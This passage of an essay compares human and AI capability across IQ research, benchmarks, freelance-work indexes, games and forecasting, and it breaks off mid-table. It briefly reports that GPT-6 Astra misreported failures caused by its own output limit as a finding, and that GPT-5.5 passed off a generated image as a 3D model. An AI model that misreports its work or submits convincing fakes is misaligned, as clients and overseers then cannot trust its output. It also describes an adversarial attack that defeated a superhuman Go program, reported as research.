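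The 66 percent is a share of the variation the model explains, which may be a small part of the total. If a model explained 3 percent of the variation in who becomes an inventor, two-thirds of that would be 2 percent. The split also depends on how researchers treat schooling. A preliminary version, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), attributed 81.7 percent to the inventors' own education and only 16.8 percent to IQ. Clever people tend to stay in education longer, so including their schooling in a model shifts some of the explained variation from intelligence to education.

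Opportunity also affects who invents. VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, a column on the same research, reports that a man whose father was at the very top of the income distribution was about ten times as likely to invent as one whose father was at the bottom. Much of that gap reflects parents' education and the sons' own IQ. But a high IQ raised the chance of inventing by more among men with richer fathers, and Aghion and colleagues take this as a sign that some talented men from poorer homes never get to use their ability.

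One likely reason for the contrast between invention and leadership is that inventors depend less on other people choosing them. A patent examiner judges whether an idea is new, and the applicant's manner hardly matters. Chief executives need a board to appoint them and employees to follow them. Inventors still need training, equipment and usually an employer.

Lubinski, in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, argues that more ability keeps helping at every level. The main evidence comes from American 12-year-olds who took a college entrance exam. Those who scored as well as the average college-bound high school senior later earned doctorates at about ten times the usual rate. Those who scored as well as the top 5 percent of such seniors earned them at about twenty times the usual rate, and also produced more patents and publications. Lubinski writes as an advocate of ability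 testing, but the Finnish figures on inventors also show the advantage continuing to the top of the scale.

To better isolate the effect of IQ, Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age, who have the same parents and much the same upbringing. The brother with the higher IQ was still more likely to become an inventor. Brothers can differ in other ways, such as health or interests, but family wealth alone can't explain the result.

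### Knowledge that people pass on

Grace argues that human success as a species doesn't come from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. The intelligence of the many people who lived between them produced most of what Bob has. He also benefits from better coordination, through banks, instant messages and trade with millions of strangers.

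Bob inherited *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich centres his account of human evolution on it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His best example is cassava, a root that can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but eating them for years could still slowly poison people.

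A clever person working alone would probably get this wrong, because someone who skipped the extra steps would save hours of work a day and notice nothing wrong for a long time. The method works even if nobody understands the chemistry, as long as each generation copies it faithfully. Henrich concludes that much of what people know is beyond what any one of them could have worked out.

In a 2004 paper, he put the role of numbers into a model. Each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their model through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. With N learners, the average skill changes each generation by

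−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short and β is how much learners vary. If α is 9 and β is 1, a group of 4,000 people loses 0.13 units of skill per generation, while a group of 10,000 gains 0.79. Faster learning also helps. In this example, lowering α by one unit has the same effect as multiplying the population by about 2.7.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its inhabitants stopped making bone tools, among other things, and he attributed these losses to their small population of a few thousand. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this in 2016, arguing that the archaeological evidence doesn't show a reliable link between population size and the complexity of tools. The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. The cassava example doesn't depend on Henrich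 being right about Tasmania.

History also supports a large role for culture. People with brains about the size of ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and steam engines about 300. People today have far more power over nature than Stone Age people did, and a change in individual brainpower can't easily explain the difference.

Grace goes further, arguing that even among people with the same culture, intelligence brings no huge advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, and says that today's geniuses live much like everyone else. These comparisons measure what clever people gain for themselves, which can be small even when their work has large effects on the world. The inventor of a cheap vaccine may live in an ordinary house, while millions of people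 live longer because of the vaccine.

Grace argues that a person twice as clever as anyone else would have a larger share of the technology everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good. This counts against a common picture of superintelligence.

### Toddlers and apes

Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, but have nothing like human technology. Esther Herrmann and colleagues investigated why in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, or following another's gaze.

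| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% correct | about 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% correct | about 35% correct |
| Orangutans | about 59% correct | about 35% correct |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests but far better on the social ones, especially at learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, rather than simply being more intelligent than apes in every way. They think these skills appear early and let children absorb what their group knows, which makes them better at everything else later.

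Critics pointed out that the conditions favoured the children. A human experimenter ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with a member of their own species. Children usually had a parent in the room, while the apes watched through a barrier. These differences may have exaggerated the social gap, but they don't explain why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tests. The children were also toddlers. Human adults are far ahead of apes at physical reasoning too, and testing toddlers can't separate the effect of culture from that of continued brain growth.

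In this account, culture still depends on intelligence, because only certain minds can absorb it well. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the animals learned a technical field such as engineering. Bostrom could still be right that a modest change in the brain gave humans their power, but much of that power developed over tens of thousands of years as people learned from one another.

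Grace also points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but have no obvious control over them. This shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically let one species dominate another. The example is weaker evidence about people and machines, because an elephant can't study gnats, write down what it learns and use that to trap them.

### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

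If people owe so much to one another, a group's ability might exceed the sum of its members' abilities. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources.

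Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, called *c*, accounted for a little over 40 percent of the differences in groups' scores, about as much as the general factor *g* does for individuals. It also predicted how well groups did at a further task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

*c* was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at reading emotions.

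Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got quite different results in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that a general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They suggested that some of the apparent pattern could come from groups that made little effort on any task.

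In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a collective factor, and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were. Woolley was defending her own finding, but the sample was far larger than the critics'. It seems safe to say that some groups are better than others at many tasks, but it is unclear how much of this is due to having clever members.

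All these groups were small and worked together for a few hours at most. A drug company has thousands of employees, with managers, records and specialized departments, and its success may depend on very different things.

### From people to machines

The Swedish income figures can't be extended far beyond the range of human scores, because an SD is defined by how those scores vary. Nearly everyone scores within three SDs of the average, and nobody has ever scored ten SDs above it. Extending the figures that far gives meaningless results. If each SD of ability adds 22 percent to labour income and 80 percent to capital income, ten SDs would multiply labour income by about 7 and capital income by more than 350.

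Intelligence scores also correlate with other traits. In Finland, the correlation between intelligence and the army's noncognitive score was 0.41. Conscripts with high intelligence scores were therefore more likely than average to be confident and to want to lead, which may explain some of their later success. Lindqvist and Vestman (2009) found that Swedish men who did badly at work, with long spells of unemployment or very low pay, tended to lack noncognitive ability rather than intelligence. A machine's abilities need not correlate in the same way. For example, a machine could be very good at solving problems but give up at the first setback, or be persistent but bad at judging people.

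Earnings and appointments also depend partly on competition. If everyone became one SD cleverer, a country would still have only one prime minister. Comparisons between people therefore show who wins a position, but are less useful for estimating what a society could achieve with far more intelligence. The results on inventors are more useful, because one person's patent doesn't usually stop others from inventing something else.

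An AI starts with a large part of the inheritance that Alice lacked, because it can learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In Henrich's model, most learners fall short of the person they copy, but a program can be copied exactly. If that shortfall, α, is zero, average skill grows in a population of any size. But an exact copy also keeps every mistake, and a thousand identical systems may all overlook the same thing. Their results would still have to vary for any of them to improve on the original.

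Much human knowledge was never written down. People learn it by copying habits and working beside someone experienced, and Grace adds that a factory embodies its builders' work even when its owner couldn't explain it. A machine could learn it too if people let it watch, practise and ask questions. It might do so quickly, since whatever one copy learned could go to all the others. Until then, even with every published paper on a process, it could fail at a step that an experienced technician would get right.

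People's rights, and whether others trust them, also affect what they get from their society, which is close to Patel's objection about power. Grace notes that an AI may not have the same rights as a person, and that employers have a reason to avoid systems whose motives they can't check, even when the work is good. She also expects the owners of AI systems to keep the wages those systems earn. An AI that designed a profitable drug would then make its owners richer and add to what everyone knows, but it would have no money to spend on its next project.

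## Tests of AI systems across many kinds of task

Several groups have used the statistics behind *g*, the general factor in human test scores, to test whether ability is also general in language models.

### Factor analysis with models instead of people

Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a few dimensions that would account for the correlations among many tests. When they use it on AI, each row of data holds the scores of a model instead of a person. The scores below are invented.

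| Model | Law | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| E | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| G | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| H | 65 | 65 | 75 |

The analyst first calculates the correlation between each pair of tests across the eight models, which here is 0.9 for every pair. The analyst then finds loadings whose products match those correlations. Here, a loading of about 0.95 on each test works. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, in this case 90 percent. Real data are messier, and the analyst may need a second or third factor to account for the rest.

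### One factor or several?

The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed scores for only 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The three were not independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

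In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores. They also found a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a related method and found that one dimension captured nearly 80 percent of the variation and three captured almost all of it.

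The number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers include. Burnell and colleagues' data included four tasks that measured how well a model predicts text, and those four formed a factor of their own, which a single such task could not have done.

A more recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI). One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many seem to measure the same thing.

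Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a single dimension as their starting point. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models have often never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best fitted the known scores using the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

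where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models on one scale. Because the method assumes one dimension, the existence of the scale is no evidence that there is only one.

Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for different subjects. One factor explains most of the differences among models of all strengths, but the ranking of the best models depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

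### What a shared factor could reflect

Suppose that models A to D in the invented table are small and cheap, and E to H are large and expensive. Within each group, every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly zero. The 0.9 correlation comes entirely from the large models being better at everything, perhaps only because their developers spent more on teaching them everything. Similarly, rich, populous countries win Olympic medals in both rowing and shooting, but this doesn't show that the two sports draw on one underlying talent.

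Size explains part of the factor in real models. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), so size could account for about half of the variation in that factor. For Ilić and Gignac's general factor, the share was 25 percent, with diminishing returns to size. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of training effort, because two developers can train networks of equal size on very different amounts of text, and one may do much more to refine the result.

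Developers can also prepare their models for popular benchmarks, as schools prepare pupils for exams. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train and test AI, extended GDPval, an OpenAI test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Five leading models scored 13 to 27 percentage points lower on the extended version than on the public one. Their ranking also changed, with Claude Fable 5 scoring lowest of the five on the public version, at 78.6 percent, and highest on the extended one, at 65.3 percent. Harder tasks could explain the drop, but the change in ranking suggests that some models were better prepared for the public tasks than others.

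Ilić and Gignac raise the same doubt in their subtitle by asking whether they have found general intelligence or *achievement*, meaning what a system has learned in training. Factor analysis cannot distinguish the two. To find out whether two skills share a mechanism, researchers would have to improve one and see whether the other improves too.

If spending more on training raises every score together, the next, more expensive model will be better at law and code whether or not the two skills have anything in common. But if they have nothing in common, there is no reason to expect gains in skills that developers neither train nor test.

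### A list of human abilities

Correlations show how models compare with one another, not whether any model is as good as a person. A model could lead every other model on every test and still do worse than people on half of them.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI models with people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design most modern IQ tests, and gives each a maximum of ten points.

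| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In two years the models gained six or more points in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but none in storing memories. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not retain what a user tells it unless other software saves a note. The common workaround is to feed the model a very long record of past events each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a way of hiding the gap. A person with the same impairment would find it hard to hold a job, but a machine that can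 reread ten thousand pages of notes in a minute may be much less limited by it, although rereading is slower and takes more computation than remembering.

The total depends on the equal weights, the kind of arbitrary choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that fall when scores are uneven, on the grounds that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning. For instance, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root gives GPT-5 a result of zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The paper combines a range of such averages and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent instead of 57.

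Even full marks would fall well short of superintelligence, because the standard is a well-educated adult rather than a Nobel laureate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that the definition leaves out the ability to act independently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a more demanding comparison, in which researchers give a sample of people and an AI system the same tests of ten mental faculties. The strictest of its hypothetical profiles is a system in the top 1 percent of people on all ten. The paper also mentions a stronger test, in which the system would have to match the best person in the sample on each faculty.

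### Freelance projects

Tests of separate abilities don't show whether a system can combine them to finish a job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore collected real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

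In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three trained reviewers compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the rate rose to 15.8 percent in later rounds. Anthropic published the latest figures in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

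| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 (Manus) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

On 240 projects, this would be a rise from 6 passes to 99 in just over a year. Some of the rise comes from better working conditions rather than better models. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI criticizing its drafts and sending them back for revision. An employer could provide the same conditions, so the gain is still real.

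In the early rounds, 46 percent of failed projects were poor in quality and 36 percent were incomplete, and some failed in more than one way. The faults in newer work are often subtler. When a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned, Fable 5 made a much better model than its predecessors had, but the rounded prongs still looked amateurish. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

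The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Because the order of difficulty differs between people and AI, AI won't necessarily master the tasks people find easy before the ones they find hard.

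Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent pass rate comes from comparing its work on each project with that of someone who does that kind of work for a living. An architect would presumably fail nearly all of the animation and audio projects, so no individual is likely to come close to Fable 5.2 across the whole set, although the specialists together still beat it on most projects. The rate counts equalling the professional as a pass, so it doesn't show how often the AI did better.

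### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

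In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' work by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. They counted a task as automated only if the work met every requirement. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same system scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set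 of research-level mathematics problems. Most people who can solve such problems would have noticed that the output limit caused the failures.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round, held in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

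A model can average 82 percent and still have a pass rate of zero, because one serious fault is enough to fail a piece of work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time. At 98 percent per requirement, that rises to 82 percent. A fairly modest improvement could therefore turn a system that always needs checking into one that mostly doesn't. This has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

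Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but they were 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. This comparison covers only a handful of tasks at one organization, whose staff set the standard themselves. Still, a single number for general capability should predict performance on new tasks, and the index did not predict this large difference.

### Are the weak areas closing?

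Some of these gaps are closing fast. In 2025, GPT-5 was marked down three points for on-the-spot reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that Chollet designed to resist memorization. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent in about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. The rise on the Remote Labor Index is harder to attribute to preparation for one kind of test, because its projects are varied.

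But weaknesses can also come back. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a fault he had thought was gone. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

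The remaining weaknesses mostly involve judgement, which is hard to grade automatically. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can give a model millions of practice problems with reliable marks. For work like the freelance projects, they would need a trustworthy judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models, but it then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human reviewers had passed 6.3 percent. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look, which takes the same skills that the models being judged lack. Training a model on such a judge's marks would partly train it to produce convincing fakes.

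Human reviewers can still mark reliably, but more slowly and at greater cost. This is a reason to expect judgement to lag behind mathematics, but not to stop improving.

Whether one system would surpass people everywhere depends on its weakest abilities, not on its average. If all its abilities doubled every year, one at a quarter of the human level would catch up in two years. If that ability didn't improve, it would stay below the human level however good the system became at mathematics. So far, most of the measured weak areas have improved, but at very different speeds. Bostrom's definition also requires superintelligence to surpass humans only in "virtually all" domains, so a system that couldn't transcribe music could still qualify.

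A more serious gap is that these tests leave out the kinds of work that factory managers, diplomats and generals spend most of their time on. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose success can only be judged after a long time. Epoch's tasks are desk work.

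## Strategy: games, forecasting and running a business

Strategy means choosing actions whose results depend on what other people do and how events turn out. Games are its simplest test, and chess players have a rating system that turns past results into predictions. In the *Elo* system, a player who leads an opponent by D rating points should score an average of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players score 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, so over a hundred games the weaker player can expect a single point, perhaps from two draws.

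Magnus Carlsen was the top-rated human chess player in March 2026, at 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. On those figures, Carlsen would score about one point in 240 games against it. The comparison is rough because ratings are comparable only among players who share opponents, and these programs play each other, not people. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the newer Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another.

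Once one side wins nearly every game, more games of the same kind can't show how far ahead it is. Handicaps can.

### Starting without a rook

Volunteers have trained versions of Leela, an open-source chess program, to start with pieces missing. In November 2025, one version played without one of its rooks against members of a Jerusalem chess club. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at the pace of a fast game, played up to a dozen opponents at once, and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92 percent.

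In March 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong player to make a winning score over 30 games against Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, finally won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

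| Leela's handicap | Time for each human | Opponents | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | about 2900 |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Mostly international masters and grandmasters | about 2600 |
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Two players only, so largely a guess | about 2600 |
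| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 2300 to 2400 |

Extra thinking time helped the humans a great deal. With a rook's head start, a player needed a rating about 500 to 600 points higher to hold Leela in a three-minute game than in a slow one. People who can slow a contest down may therefore need a much smaller advantage in resources.

Leela also plays differently against people. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that it tends to play the trickiest move rather than the strongest, and avoids exchanging pieces because exchanges make its opponent's material advantage easier to use. This works very well against humans but badly against other programs. Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew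 a match of very fast games in which it had no queen. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player says that facing it feels like playing while tired, with one blunder after another.

Handicap games also show that programs had room to improve that ordinary games had hidden. Kaufman recalls that about ten years ago, the best program was roughly level with typical grandmasters in fast games when it started without a knight. Nobody then could have inferred from its wins in ordinary games that a program could one day compete with the same players after starting without a rook.

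But a rook is worth only 5 of the 39 points each side starts with, or 13 percent, by the usual beginner's count of piece values. A government can outnumber a rival's forces ten to one, and no chess player who lost nine-tenths of their pieces could expect skill to make up the difference.

### Bluffing and bargaining

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole position, poker players have to act without knowing their opponents' cards. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself for eight days, using computing that would have cost about $150. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of about $5 a hand at stakes where the larger compulsory bet was $100. Even after a statistical method removed much of the luck, the result was only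 about twice its margin of error. Pluribus did not need to read faces, and it mixed its bets so that opponents could not work out what it held.

Diplomacy is harder for a program because calculation alone isn't enough. Seven players negotiate in private before they all move their armies at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Researchers at Meta trained a program purely against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where nobody needs allies, but did badly in the seven-player game among players with human habits, because it had learned conventions that only its own copies shared.

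Meta's *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a successor, Cicero, which drew additional skill from a model of human play and a language model. The model of human play, learned from records of past games, kept Cicero's plans close to what people might do and expect. Cicero predicted everyone's moves, chose its own, and then used the language model to write messages that fit this plan, proposing moves that would suit both itself and the recipient. Separate filters removed messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much.

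Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available points, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. It played at the level of a strong human, but not at a superhuman level. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won mainly through its tactics, and that people were still better at persuading and deceiving each other.

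### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Programs have been far stronger than any human at Go since about 2017. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could easily beat the second program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur on the research team, used the same method to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

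The same group tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They studied a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the trap, put a second version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a third on a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 percent of its games against the first version and most of its games against the others, usually with a variation on the ring.

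A system that is superhuman on average can therefore have a weakness that even a mediocre opponent can exploit, and the weakness can survive attempts to remove it. This is only modest comfort for people hoping to resist a superintelligence, because the attacking program found the weakness through a huge number of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo. An army facing a new kind of enemy could not lose thousands of battles to find a similar one.

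### What a game leaves out

Computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), called games "a very, very unusual thing." He was referring to the fact that chess and Go players can see everything in the game. Pluribus and Cicero have since dealt with hidden cards and hidden intentions, but games are still unusual in other ways.

The rules of a game don't change during play, and everyone agrees who has won. In business or war, one side can often win by changing the rules, for example by getting a law passed or bringing in an unexpected ally. A game also ends within hours, so a program can play millions of them and learn from each result. It can return to a position and try a different move, which a government that has started a war can't do. Players also normally begin with equal resources, so the result reflects skill. Handicap games change the starting balance by only a few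 pieces, and both sides still have the same right to move, whereas an AI system competing with people may have no right to own a company or command anyone.

Games therefore show that machines can far exceed people at choosing moves when they have enough practice. Forecasting and running a business are more direct tests of whether machines can do so when practice is scarce.

### Forecasting world events

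To choose between plans, a strategist has to judge what is likely to happen. *Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections, wars and price changes. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. It uses the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting an event that occurs as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The published index converts the average score B, after an adjustment for how hard the questions were, into

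100 × (1 − √B)

On this scale 100 is perfect, and, as Epoch AI notes, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess.

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

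Some of the questions ask about regular data series, such as share prices. On a preliminary list, 17 AI entries had already passed the superforecasters on these. The other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often require judgement about something that has happened only once. Cassi's system was slightly ahead on these too, but its lead was well within the range of chance.

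An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the humans made their forecasts in one session in July 2024, on different questions from those the newer systems answered. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had too many questions and too little time, while AI developers have since been able to study the types of question. These complaints are fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

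Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another problem. On market questions, participants see the market price, which is already a good forecast. The institute's basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, though they could have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed reasonable signs of improving on it, with scores of 76.6 and 75.6. The two are therefore about equal, and their improvement on the market price is fairly small.

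The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same new questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave)

If an event happens after the bots forecast a 60 percent chance of it and the professionals forecast 75 percent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.75), or about −22. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for each season.

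| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
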